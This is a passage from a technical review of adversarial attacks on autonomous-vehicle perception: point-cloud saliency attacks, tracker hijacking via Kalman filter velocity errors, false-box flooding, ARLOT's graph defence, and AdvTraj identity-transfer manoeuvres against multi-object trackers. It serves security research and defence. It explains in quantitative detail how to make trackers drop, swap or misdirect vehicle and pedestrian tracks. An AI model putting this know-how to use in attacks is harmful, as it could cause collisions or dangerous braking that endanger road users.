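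Some evidence suggests that different classifiers rely on similar points. Pang and colleagues marked the 200 most important of 1,024 points for several networks and found overlap, for instance on the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. Two random selections of that size would share about 39 points. They then weighted the network's internal features by importance when computing perturbations, which transferred better than those of earlier attacks. But the objects were clean and isolated, and an aeroplane's wings are an obvious feature. A car behind a lamp post, with only 40 points on it, leaves far fewer points to choose from.

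Detectors partly agree on which points matter in real driving scenes. Schinagl and colleagues found that the head and shoulders were the most important region of pedestrians and cyclists for every detector they analysed. For cars, all three main detectors used the roof, but the windscreen pillars mattered little to PointPillars, more to SECOND and most to PV-RCNN. The researchers attribute this difference to input format, since PointPillars loses fine structures in its coarse pillars while PV-RCNN also processes individual points.

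*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, from June 2026, tests whether such differences matter to an attacker. Its method, Saliency-LiDAR, computes importance with integrated gradients, moving an object's points step by step from a reference position to their true places and adding up the detector's gradients along the way. It then turns each object into a 64-by-32 grid and adds the grids of thousands of objects into one map per class. Building the maps requires full access to the source detector, but each finished map is a small file that an attacker can reuse on any object of its class. To test the maps, *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* digitally removes or shifts points in the most important one-degree wedges of the sensor's view and counts the objects the detector no longer finds.

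The maps of the two detectors differed. PointPillars relied most on one corner of the car, and SECOND on an L-shaped region along two sides. Yet attacks guided by the PointPillars map hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, compared with 88.1% for attacks guided by SECOND's own map. This result is encouraging for transfer but casts some doubt on the maps. If SECOND's map accurately ranked the regions SECOND relies on, another detector's map should not beat it by almost seven points.

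The size of the perturbation may explain this. The test altered 30 of the 50 wedges that cover the region around the car, and when more than half are altered, two quite different rankings select many of the same wedges. The results for transfer between datasets are similar. Against PointPillars on nuScenes with 20 wedges, a map from KITTI hid 96.6% of cars and a map from nuScenes hid 96.0%, while perturbing the middle of the car hid only 73% to 78%. The choice of map mattered more on KITTI, where its own map hid 88.4% and the nuScenes map hid 83.8%. Knowing that the edges of a car matter more than its middle clearly helps, but it is uncertain whether the finer ranking transfers. A test with three or five wedges would be more informative.

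Results from other models are less encouraging. *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* (Ciprián-Sánchez, 2025) reports only low to middling transfer between architectures that assign a class to each point. The detectors compared in Saliency-LiDAR are also more alike than P2B and M2Track, since both work on a grid and process one frame at a time. P2B compares a search area with a template, so its useful points are those that resemble the template, while M2Track compares two moments, so its useful points may be those that show how far the car has moved. Points on a long flat side panel can match the template well and still give almost no information about forward motion.

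A detector's occlusion map ranks points only by how they affect whether the detector finds the car, which is only part of the problem for a multi-object tracker. A map for identity would have to score each deleted subset of points by whether the car keeps its track ID over several frames, which requires running detection and association together for every sample.

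## From perturbed detections to broken tracks

A multi-object tracker can carry an object through a short gap in detection and discard boxes that fit no track, but it can also turn a brief error into a lasting one, so a fall in the detector's score doesn't show what happens to the tracks. The outcome depends heavily on whether the corrupted frames are consecutive and whether the attack removes a box or moves it. Most of the evidence comes from camera trackers. Direct tests on LiDAR multi-object trackers are rare, and the two clearest come from studies of vehicles that share data.

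### A timeline of missed frames

AB3DMOT ends a track at its third consecutive missed frame and confirms a new one once it has a first detection and three further matches. Suppose a perturbation hides a car with identity number 1 from the detector in some frames. The table shows the car's identity number over time. Brackets mean the track continues on prediction alone, and a dash means the car has no confirmed track.

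| Frame | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in 4 and 5 | 1 | (1) | (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden in 4, 5 and 6 | 1 | (1) | (1) | – | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden in 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11 | 1 | (1) | (1) | 1 | (1) | (1) | 1 | (1) | (1) | 1 |

Hiding the car for a third consecutive frame removes it from the tracker's output for four frames and gives it a new identity number. Hiding it in six frames out of eight has neither effect if the detector finds it in every third frame and the predictions stay close enough to match the detections. Ranking the two attacks by the detector's miss rate would therefore put the less damaging one first.

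If the attack hides the car in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, the average wait for $R$ consecutive misses is

$$\frac{p^{-R} - 1}{1 - p} \text{ frames.}$$

For $R = 3$ and $p = 0.5$ this is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds on KITTI. If the rooftop object that hid 77% of cars from the detector PIXOR also hid any given car in a random 77% of frames, it would need about five frames. With the camera setting of $R = 60$ at 30 frames per second, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames would need about three minutes, and one that succeeds in 98% about four seconds. The true waits are probably shorter, because the same viewing angle or distance can cause several misses in a row.

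A false box that appears in only one frame never becomes a track, but once a false track exists, the tracker keeps it through gaps in detection. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and wrote rules for how errors spread through a vehicle's software. Under those rules, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames counts as intermittent, and tracking can make its errors continuous. The rules are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they follow from how track management works.

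### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues found in 2019 that moving a box disrupts tracking far more efficiently than hiding it. Their attack on 2D camera trackers, called tracker hijacking, removes the target's true box from the detector's output and creates a similar one slightly to the side, close enough that the association step matches it to the existing track. This gives the track a false velocity. When the attack stops and the detector finds the real object again, the track has moved too far away to match it.

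The Kalman filter makes this possible because it never observes velocity directly. It infers velocity from the gap between where it predicted the object and where the detector found it. Let $r = x_{\text{det}} - x_{\text{pred}}$ be that gap in one dimension. As well as moving the position by a share $K_x$ of this gap, the filter corrects the velocity:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{pred}} + K_v\, r, \qquad K_v = \frac{c}{\sigma^2_{\text{pred}} + \sigma^2_{\text{det}}}.$$

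Here $c$ is the covariance between the errors in predicted position and velocity. It is positive because a car that moves faster than estimated will also be further ahead than predicted. This correction lets the filter follow a car that accelerates or changes lanes. When a detection is missing, there is no $r$, so the filter keeps its velocity estimate and continues along the old path, which is usually about right. A shifted detection instead causes the filter to correct the velocity using a false position.

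At 10 frames per second and with $K_x = 0.5$, a standard constant-velocity filter has a $K_v$ of about 1.7 per second for a long-established track. Suppose the false box lies one metre to the side of the prediction in three consecutive frames.

| Frame | Error in predicted position | Error after the update | Error in velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacked) | 0 m | 0.50 m | 1.7 m/s |
| 2 (attacked) | 0.67 m | 1.17 m | 3.4 m/s |
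| 3 (attacked) | 1.51 m | 2.01 m | 5.1 m/s |
| 4 (attack over) | 2.53 m | | |

In frame 4 the detector finds the car again, but the predicted box is 2.5 metres to one side. The car is 1.8 metres wide, so the two boxes no longer touch, and the KITTI version of AB3DMOT would not match them. It would drop the old track two frames later, at the third miss in a row, and give the car a new number. The nuScenes version accepts centres up to 10 metres apart and would probably match the car to its old track. A loose matching rule therefore admits larger false shifts but also makes recovery easier.

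The deletion rule involves a similar trade-off. Keeping tracks for 60 frames protects them against hidden boxes, but it also lets a hijacked track survive for two seconds. At 5.1 m/s, the track would drift about 10 metres, perhaps across the path of the vehicle doing the tracking. In AB3DMOT, a hijacked track disappears after about 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues tested this with the image detector YOLOv3 on 20 clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, which they chose by hand from a random sample of 100. In half the clips they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other half they tried to make a car ahead appear to leave it. They altered the recorded images digitally and counted an attack as successful if the target's box matched no existing track after the attack stopped.

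Hijacking took two to three frames on average, and with three attacked frames it succeeded almost every time. Only hiding the object succeeded in at most about 25% of cases before reaching the deletion limit, mostly by chance, when the camera car turned while the object was hidden and the old prediction no longer pointed at it. Parked cars were easier to hijack than moving ones because they were already drifting out of the way relative to the camera car, so a false velocity towards the road differed more from their real motion.

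Attacking a single frame succeeded 50% of the time when the filter's setting for detection noise was 0.1, and 30% of the time when it was 0.01. The equations above would suggest the opposite, because a lower noise setting gives detections more weight. The limit on how far a false box can move and still match the track probably also matters.

### Flooding a tracker with false boxes

Fooling the detector alone can be enough to disrupt tracking, although it is not enough when the attack erases one object, as the title of the 2019 paper *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* says. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) used only the detector's gradient to perturb whole camera images in the driving simulator CARLA, so that the detector returned large numbers of small false boxes. They passed the resulting detections to four standard 2D trackers: SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT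 and OC-SORT.

With YOLOv3 as the detector, HOTA fell from 53–56 to 15–17, depending on the tracker. With YOLOv4, which produced fewer and larger false boxes, it fell to 25–27. The lowest MOTA was −773%, or nearly nine errors for every true box. The attack carried its perturbation from one frame to the next, refining it by one step each time. The first frames had few false boxes, and tracking hardly suffered there.

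Wu and colleagues also computed one universal perturbation on a single simulated map and applied it to every frame of the other maps. It lowered the scores less, partly because YOLOv3 labelled most of the false boxes as birds and YOLOv4 labelled them as chairs, and a system that tracks vehicles discards both. This filtering happens before association and uses labels rather than motion, so it would offer no protection against false boxes labelled "car".

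These results are compatible with the 2019 study. Large numbers of false boxes can sharply lower MOTA and HOTA even when many real objects keep their tracks, while hijacking one car's track barely affects either score in a busy scene.

### Statistical gates

Many trackers use a statistical gate, which rejects a detection that lies too far from the prediction given the expected errors. In one dimension, a gate that passes 99% of genuine detections accepts those with

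$$\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{pred}} + \sigma^2_{\text{det}}} \le 6.63 .$$

If both standard deviations are 30 centimetres, which is consistent with $K_x = 0.5$, the gate accepts anything within 1.09 metres of the prediction. All three false boxes in the hijacking example pass. In frame 4, the real car is 2.5 metres from the prediction, so the gate, which is meant to exclude bad detections, rejects the car's correct detection.

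*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu et al., 2021) tested a 99% gate of this kind. Its tracker combined a camera-LiDAR detector with a Kalman filter that estimated position, velocity and acceleration five times a second. The attack added false LiDAR points without knowledge of the detection model.

In a simulated attack on an intersection scene, eight of ten attempts produced a false detection that the gate accepted. After two seconds, the tracker showed a false vehicle on a collision course, with impact predicted about a second later. In a motorway scene, the tracker already had a precise track of the car ahead. Five attacked frames, spread over one second, made that car appear to accelerate away, although the distance between the two vehicles was constant. An adaptive cruise control system using this track would speed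 up towards the real car.

These are case studies of one scene each, so they show that the gate can fail but not how often. The set-up also left out much of what makes multi-object tracking difficult to attack. Each object had its own filter, and the detector returned at most one 3D box for each object in the camera image. A false box therefore replaced the true one, and the two were never both candidates for the same track. AB3DMOT compares all the boxes with all the tracks, so a true box that survived the attack could still be matched to its track.

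Hallyburton and colleagues point out that tracking suppresses isolated errors, partly because of the gate. The gate fails against gradual errors because it tests each detection separately. In a standard Kalman filter, the uncertainty depends on how many detections arrive and their assumed noise, not on where they land, so a third box near the edge of the gate is as acceptable as the first. A test across several frames would be stricter. In the example, each false box is 2.4 standard deviations from the prediction, always on the same side. Random detection errors would produce three such boxes in a row less than once in a million times. However, real lane changes also produce a run of errors on one side, so such a test would need a higher threshold than this calculation implies.

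### AB3DMOT under point perturbation

The baseline results in *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* are the most direct published test on a LiDAR multi-object tracker. The study uses V2V4Real, a dataset recorded on real roads by two connected vehicles, a Tesla and a car called Astuff. Each vehicle runs the LiDAR detector SECOND. A white-box attack takes 40 gradient steps to raise SECOND's training loss, moving each point by at most 20 or 25 centimetres. The table shows the results when AB3DMOT tracked objects from each vehicle's detections separately, with drop rates in brackets.

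| | Clean | 20 cm | 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, detection (mAP) | 48.8 | 9.2 (81%) | 1.6 (97%) |
| Tesla, scaled AMOTA | 49.7 | 33.7 (32%) | 19.1 (62%) |
| Tesla, unscaled AMOTA | 17.0 | 7.5 (56%) | 2.5 (86%) |
| Tesla, mostly tracked | 39.9 | 12.9 (68%) | 5.9 (85%) |
| Astuff, detection (mAP) | 46.9 | 14.1 (70%) | 5.0 (89%) |
| Astuff, scaled AMOTA | 56.8 | 44.8 (21%) | 27.5 (52%) |
| Astuff, unscaled AMOTA | 21.1 | 13.0 (39%) | 5.9 (72%) |
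| Astuff, mostly tracked | 45.1 | 24.8 (45%) | 10.7 (76%) |

At 20 centimetres, the Tesla's detection score fell by 81% but its scaled AMOTA fell by only 32%. The gap suggests that the tracker compensates for much of the loss in detection, though some of it may come from the scoring. In tracking, a box counts as correct with an overlap of 0.25, while detection scoring usually requires more, so a displaced box can be a missed detection and still count as correct for tracking.

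The "mostly tracked" row gives the percentage of objects that the tracker follows for more than 80% of the time they are present. At the smaller limit, this percentage fell about twice as fast as scaled AMOTA. The tracker still found many of the objects some of the time, but it could no longer follow them for most of their path. The study doesn't report identity switches separately, so these figures can't show how often an object came back under a new number.

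The results also cannot show how much of the loss was specifically adversarial, because there was no control with random displacements of the same size. The attack had full access to the detector, so the results don't measure transfer. They do show that an attack computed without using AB3DMOT's filter or association step can seriously damage its tracks.

### The least-squares graph defence

The study's main subject is a defence called ARLOT, which combines the detections of both cars. It matches boxes that appear to show the same object, then treats all the boxes as points in a graph in which every box has a link to every other. For each coordinate it solves

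$$\min_{\mathbf{u}}\ \|\mathbf{L}\mathbf{u} - \boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{c}\|^2 .$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ holds the corrected box centres. $\mathbf{L}$ is the graph's Laplacian matrix, and $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{u}$ adds up each box's offsets from all the others. The first term keeps these sums close to their original values $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The second term pulls each box towards an anchor in $\mathbf{c}$. For an object that both cars detect, the anchor is the centre reported by one of them. ARLOT solves the problem twice, taking these centres from each car in turn. It matches the existing tracks to the first set of corrected boxes, then tries to match the remaining tracks to the second set.

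For example, the attacked car may place an object one metre off while the other car places it correctly. If the offsets in $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ come from the detected boxes, which is how the method's description reads, anchoring on the correct car reduces the error to 0.4 metres but also pushes the correct box 0.4 metres the other way.

With more boxes the correction shrinks. Let $\mathbf{u}_0$ be the detected centres and $N$ the number of boxes, and let bars denote averages over all the boxes. The solution is

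$$\mathbf{u} = \bar{c} + \frac{N^2(\mathbf{u}_0 - \bar{u}_0) + (\mathbf{c} - \bar{c})}{N^2 + 1}.$$

For large $N$, this shifts all the boxes together and leaves their arrangement almost unchanged. In a scene with 20 boxes, the one-metre error would shrink only to 0.95 metres. Unless the implementation differs from the printed equations, the graph should therefore help mainly when the attack displaces many boxes in the same direction. The second round of matching may account for much of ARLOT's advantage, but the experiments do not test it separately from the graph.

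The next table compares the scaled AMOTA of ARLOT and two other systems that combine both cars' detections. One is the V2V4Real dataset's own pipeline, which feeds these detections into AB3DMOT. The other, DMSTrack, matches tracks to one car's detections and then to the other's.

| | Clean | Tesla attacked, 20 cm | Tesla attacked, 25 cm | Both attacked, 20 cm | Both attacked, 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
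| V2V4Real pipeline | 80.9 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 40.1 |
| DMSTrack | 84.4 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 42.2 |
| ARLOT | 83.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 46.1 |

A second car that is not under attack helps far more than the choice of method. With the Tesla attacked at 25 centimetres, AB3DMOT scored 19.1 on the Tesla's detections alone, while the weakest system that combined data from both cars scored 66.8. When both cars were attacked at 25 centimetres, DMSTrack lost 42 points. ARLOT scored 3.9 points higher than DMSTrack, recovering about a tenth of that loss.

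The abstract of *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* gives a much larger figure, an improvement of up to 23.3%. This is the relative difference between unscaled AMOTAs of 14.7 for ARLOT and 11.9 for the V2V4Real pipeline, a gap of 2.8 points. The comparison also rotates every point cloud by 22.5 degrees before detection as a simple defence against the perturbation, although the abstract describes ARLOT as working without additional defences. With both cars attacked at 25 centimetres, the rotation raised DMSTrack's scaled AMOTA from 42.2 to 48.2, a larger gain than came from switching from DMSTrack to ARLOT. With the rotation, DMSTrack and ARLOT had almost identical scores.

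The attack was not adapted to the defence. It raises each detector's loss separately and includes neither the graph nor the matching between cars. An attacker who knew about ARLOT could look for perturbations that displace both cars' boxes for the same object in the same direction, which would make the anchors wrong too. The reported recovery is therefore an upper estimate of what the defence would achieve against such an attacker.

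### Damage without a broken track

An attack can make a track harmful without breaking it. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied vehicles that share the intermediate features of their LiDAR networks. An attacking vehicle sends altered features that shift a nearby car's position in the victim's detections over three frames, by at most 0.5 metres in each frame. The attacker has full access to the detection model but no knowledge of the tracker, which is AB3DMOT in the paper's tests.

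The resulting "cumulative" tracking error was about 1.4 metres. This is presumably the sum over the three frames, since the shift in each frame was at most half a metre. This led to a median error of 3 to 5 metres over the next two seconds in the model that predicts where each car will go. A small error in position can imply a large error in motion because a shift of half a metre within a tenth of a second looks like a sideways speed of 5 m/s.

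A shifted box might not affect standard tracking scores at all. If a box 1.8 metres wide slides half a metre sideways, its overlap with the true box is still 0.57, enough to count as correct on KITTI, and its identity number stays the same. Yet in closed-loop simulation, where the victim's braking affected what happened next, the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. In 4 of 10 other runs, it delayed braking for a real obstacle.

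Earlier defences, which look for large disagreements between vehicles, detected at most 13% of these attacks. A new defence that compares features only around important objects detected 58% to 84% in simulated scenarios and about half in scenarios from real recordings. It raised false alarms in 5% of clean cases. In single-frame tests with weaker false features, it detected only 9% to 15% of attacks, but these attacks moved boxes less reliably.

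### Few direct tests exist

Apart from these two studies, most published work on LiDAR attacks does not examine tracking. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, listed multi-object tracking among the tasks their attack should affect, but tested only detection. The attack corrupts the vehicle's estimate of its own movement, which its software uses to correct each LiDAR sweep. Perturbations computed on one detector lowered another detector's mAP on nuScenes from 35.4 to 14.8. Random errors of similar size reduced the first detector's average precision on easy cars from 47.4 to 5.7, so much of this damage may not need an optimised attack.

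*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) traces how LiDAR errors affect the predicted paths of other vehicles, but it targets the prediction model rather than the tracker. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports how attacks change the numbers of false and missed boxes on nuScenes and Waymo. Those totals can't show whether the misses were consecutive, which the timeline suggests matters more than their number.

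There seems to be no comparable published test of the tracker built on CenterPoint, a widely used LiDAR detector, and results for AB3DMOT may not carry over to it. CenterPoint's network estimates each object's velocity directly from the point cloud, and its tracker uses that estimate to link boxes between frames. The tracker has no Kalman filter in which a false velocity could build up over several frames, but a perturbation could corrupt the network's velocity estimate in a single frame.

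## AdvTraj: misleading trackers by movement alone

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvTraj, an attack that leaves the boxes correct, whereas the attacks described so far all make a detector or tracker return wrong ones. In AdvTraj, one road user (the attacker) moves so that the tracker gives the attacker's identity number to another road user (the target), which the paper calls an identity transfer. After an ordinary identity switch the old number may disappear, but after an identity transfer the tracker keeps using it for the target.

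Wang and colleagues first presented AdvTraj at a security conference in December 2024. Its surrogate is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. In simulated tests with pedestrians, AdvTraj succeeded every time on SORT and up to 93% of the time on five newer trackers, which date from 2021 to 2023. All six are multi-object trackers, but they follow 2D boxes in camera images, so these results are not about 3D tracking.

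### When the wrong match is cheaper

Like AB3DMOT, SORT combines a constant-velocity Kalman filter with the Hungarian algorithm, but it tracks 2D boxes. It scores each possible match between a detection and a prediction as 1 minus their overlap, then chooses the set of matches with the lowest total score.

Suppose two people are walking to the right in the image, and both boxes are 60 pixels wide and equally high. The attacker catches up with the target and then suddenly stops. The detector correctly finds the attacker at pixel 80, but the filter still has the old speed and predicts 104. The target is at 100, and its prediction is slightly behind, at 95. Two such boxes that are $s$ pixels apart have a matching cost of $2s/(60+s)$, which gives these costs:

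| | Attacker's track, predicted at 104 | Target's track, predicted at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, detected at 80 | 0.571 | 0.400 |
| Target, detected at 100 | 0.125 | 0.154 |

The correct matches total 0.571 + 0.154 = 0.725 and the swapped ones total 0.400 + 0.125 = 0.525. The tracker chooses the lower total, so it swaps the two people's ID numbers. As the target walks on and the attacker stays behind, each ID number remains with the wrong person.

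The swap works only because the target's prediction is off by five pixels. If the prediction were exactly right, at 100, 1 minus overlap would add up to 0.571 for the correct matches and 0.625 for the swapped ones. With an exact prediction, the swapped matches can never have a lower total, because 1 minus overlap obeys the triangle inequality. Going from the attacker's detection to the attacker's prediction via the target can't be shorter than going directly. The attacker therefore depends on small errors in a track that they don't control.

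Such errors are common. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) calculates that people in one standard set of pedestrian videos move only about two pixels sideways between frames, so a one-pixel error greatly changes the estimated speed. In the example, an error of one pixel would be enough if the attacker's prediction fell exactly on the target.

### How AdvTraj chooses a movement

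Let $D_a$ and $D_b$ be the detected boxes of the attacker and the target, $P_a$ and $P_b$ their predicted boxes, and $c$ the matching cost. With no one else nearby, the numbers swap if

$$c(D_a, P_b) + c(D_b, P_a) < c(D_a, P_a) + c(D_b, P_b).$$

This condition gets around the problem that the Hungarian algorithm's output has no useful gradient, because the costs themselves change smoothly. The attacker can't move the target, so AdvTraj looks for the attacker's own next step on the ground, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, that solves

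$$\min_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \le \epsilon}\; c\big(D_a(\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, P_b\big) + c\big(P_a^{+}(\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, P_b^{+}\big),$$

where $+$ marks the prediction for the following frame. The first term draws the attacker's detected box towards the target's prediction, and the second draws the attacker's next prediction towards the target's.

To calculate $D_a(\boldsymbol{\delta})$, AdvTraj shifts the attacker's 3D box along the ground and projects its eight corners into the image. This requires the camera's position and angle. The optimisation adds the distance between the boxes' centres to the cost so that it also works before the boxes touch. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps a pedestrian's speed below 3.5 metres per second. AdvTraj repeats the calculation for every frame until the swap has a lower cost.

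In the resulting paths, the attacker gets close to the target and then either slows abruptly, so that the tracker's prediction overshoots, or speeds up abruptly, so that the prediction lags behind. Wang and colleagues call these two patterns "universal adversarial maneuvers" because a person can perform them without any calculation. The person still has to adapt them to each target, so they are general patterns rather than universal perturbations.

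AdvTraj uses genuine images with no sensor perturbation, so there is no distortion to measure with a Chamfer distance and nothing for a defence that cleans the detector's input to remove.

### Results in the simulator

Wang and colleagues ran 100 randomised simulations in CARLA for each of three scenes: pedestrians seen from a high, fixed surveillance camera, from a stopped car as they cross in front of it, and from a car driving at 20 km/h as they walk alongside the road. The simulator gave the trackers exact bounding boxes ten times a second, so no error could come from the detector. An attack counted as successful only if the two pedestrians' ID numbers swapped and stayed swapped.

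The table shows success rates. The baseline, in brackets, is the rate of wrong identities between two people on random crossing paths. The last column comes from 100 further simulations with cars in adjacent lanes, which have no baseline.

| | Surveillance | Crossing | Alongside | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT (surrogate) | 100% (0%) | 100% (15%) | 100% (6%) | 83% |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 45% (16%) | 66% (5%) | 74% |
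| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 69% (15%) | 69% (3%) | 80% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 74% (15%) | 80% (4%) | 83% |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 78% (12%) | 79% (10%) | 56% |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 77% (6%) | 85% (2%) | 40% |

The 93% is the highest of 15 transfer results with pedestrians. Their average of 77% is still very strong transfer, compared with 6% without an attack. With cars, even the white-box attack on SORT failed in 17% of cases.

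Another simulation, of a single staged scene, tested the attack's effect on Baidu's Apollo driving software. Two pedestrians walked along a pavement, and one stopped after the transfer. The other inherited a path that appeared to turn towards the road, and Apollo braked hard to avoid a person who was not crossing. A broken track often has no such effect because the affected object has to be close to the vehicle and interacting with it, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their review of sensor attacks.

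### Why it transfers so well

Attack transfer between single-object LiDAR trackers depends on separately trained networks having similar weaknesses, but SORT's prediction and association steps have no trained weights. The five newer trackers also predict motion with a Kalman filter, which is the standard version in all but StrongSORT, and choose the set of matches with the lowest total mismatch. Wu and colleagues describe the same combination in the trackers they tested in November 2026. A sudden stop makes the prediction overshoot in all of these trackers, so an attacker who plans for SORT has also planned for most of what the others do.

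OC-SORT is a good example because Cao and colleagues designed it for irregular motion. When OC-SORT recovers a track after a gap, it reruns the filter along a path between the last detection before the gap and the new one. But the simulated detector never missed anyone, so there were few gaps to repair. OC-SORT also penalises matches that would change a track's direction. In the final stage of both patterns, the attacker walks in the same direction as the target and changes only speed, so this penalty can't help much.

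Deep OC-SORT, BoT-SORT and StrongSORT also compare people's appearance, using features from a neural network. This didn't help in the simulations, because the attacker and target looked identical. With pedestrians, the attack succeeded an average of 80% of the time against these three trackers, and 72% against ByteTrack and OC-SORT, which use only motion. *StrongSORT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) bases 98% of the matching cost on appearance and 2% on motion. If two people look the same, the four appearance costs of matching their two tracks to their two detections are similar, so motion can decide the match despite its small weight.

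### Tests with real people

Wang and colleagues then had team members perform the two patterns by eye, with YOLOv5 as the detector. They filmed from a rooftop and from the bonnet of a car in an empty car park. The table averages the three scenes, again with the no-attack rate in brackets. Here a transfer in either direction counted as success.

| | Uses appearance | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
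|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | no | 33% (13%) | 32% (12%) |
| ByteTrack | no | 33% (13%) | 28% (10%) |
| OC-SORT | no | 34% (7%) | 34% (8%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | yes | 40% (15%) | 25% (9%) |
| BoT-SORT | yes | 21% (6%) | 8% (1%) |
| StrongSORT | yes | 5% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

These rates are far lower than in the simulator, even though the criterion was looser. Zhang and colleagues see precise execution as the main difficulty for attacks that use planned paths, and here nobody was following a computed path. The detector also missed people who were partly hidden. The camera recorded 30 frames a second instead of 10, which probably lowered the rates too, because the same change of speed then produces only about a third of the prediction error in the first frame.

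In fifteen trials with two real cars, the attack succeeded 10 times against OC-SORT, 5 times against SORT and never against StrongSORT. With so few trials, the difference between OC-SORT and SORT could easily be due to chance.

StrongSORT resisted identity transfer, but the attack still disrupted its tracking. In the surveillance tests, the attacker ended up with a new ID number in 60% of attempts on StrongSORT and 80% on BoT-SORT. The sudden change of speed had separated the attacker from the old track, even though the target did not take it over.

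Wang and colleagues suggest that StrongSORT's robustness may come from its modified Kalman filter and from a smoothing method that fills gaps in tracks. The smoothing is an unlikely explanation because Du and colleagues present it as an optional offline step in an extended version, StrongSORT++, and it can't change matches the tracker has already made. The modified filter gives confident detections more weight, which should shorten an overshoot but can't prevent it in the first frame. StrongSORT's heavy weighting of appearance seems more important.

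But giving appearance more weight isn't enough to protect a tracker. DeepSORT, the older tracker on which Du and colleagues based StrongSORT, matches by appearance and uses motion only to exclude unlikely pairs. The attack succeeded on DeepSORT in 50% to 75% of real-world attempts, though the tracker also confused people in 22.5% to 40% of cases without any attack. DeepSORT stores features from a track's last 100 frames and uses whichever is most similar to the new detection. If one person's box briefly includes part of another person, that single bad entry can cause a wrong match later. StrongSORT instead keeps a running average, in which each new frame counts for 10%, and extracts its features with a stronger network.

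Appearance features also give an attacker a new target. *BankTweak* describes a digital attack that plants altered features in this kind of store and causes lasting identity switches without moving any boxes. Wu and colleagues favour improving the filter and the matching step partly because extra neural networks may add attack surfaces, but AdvTraj shows that these components can be attacked too.

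### Would 3D boxes prevent it?

Wang and colleagues proposed adding depth from LiDAR or several cameras but did not test this. The idea is sound because two people at different distances from the camera can overlap in an image while standing well apart. Weng and colleagues found that, even without an attack, replacing AB3DMOT's 3D Kalman filter with a 2D one raised identity switches on KITTI cars from 0 to 7.

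How much 3D boxes would help depends on the matching rule. For cars on KITTI, AB3DMOT requires some 3D overlap. Cars in adjacent lanes don't overlap, so sudden braking could not swap their ID numbers as long as the predictions stay in their lanes. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT matches by the distance between centres. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, the distances for the two wrong matches add up to at least 7 metres, so a swap would require prediction errors that total more than that. Half a second of hard braking causes an error of only about one metre, though errors could build up over several frames if the filter corrects slowly.

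Pedestrians are harder to protect because they walk closer together, and AB3DMOT matches them by centre distance on KITTI as well. For two people walking in line, swapping their tracks can give a smaller total distance only if the attacker's predicted position passes the target's. With the filter gains from the hijacking example and ten frames a second, the predicted position of someone who stops instantly from 2 m/s overshoots by at most about 27 centimetres, which is too little to pass a target 60 centimetres away. At two frames a second, the first prediction alone would overshoot by a metre, which is enough.

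Transfer might also be weaker because matching rules vary more among 3D trackers. *3D Multiple Object Tracking on Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a successor to AB3DMOT that uses a distance scaled by uncertainty instead of overlap. It also replaces the Hungarian algorithm with greedy matching, which accepts the lowest-cost pair first. Greedy matching would make the same mistake in the numerical example, since 0.125 is the lowest cost in the table. But a path optimised for overlap may not work well against a tracker that uses scaled distance.

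3D boxes also have to be accurate, which is less certain when they come from cameras. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) digitally added a fixed pattern to cars in nuScenes images. As the viewing angle changed, the detector's 3D boxes drifted sideways, so the cars appeared to be cutting in. In tests with two sets of tracking and planning software, one built on AB3DMOT, up to 87.5% of attacks led to hard braking. Unlike AdvTraj, this attack fools the detector.

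### Better motion models

The other defence Wang and colleagues discuss is a more flexible motion model, such as an extended Kalman filter or a particle filter. Cao and colleagues explain that camera trackers rarely use either because the extended filter still needs an assumed pattern of motion and particle filters require far more computation. Neither could reliably predict that someone is about to stop. Tuning the tracker to tolerate sudden changes of speed is also possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that this could cause more identity switches in normal traffic.

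A tracker could also postpone the decision. In the example, a few more frames would show that one person has stopped and the other has kept walking. Bewley and colleagues discuss older methods that keep several possible matchings while the evidence is unclear. They rejected these methods for SORT because the delay makes them unsuitable for online tracking and the computation grows exponentially with the number of objects.

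## Trackers that learn detection and association together

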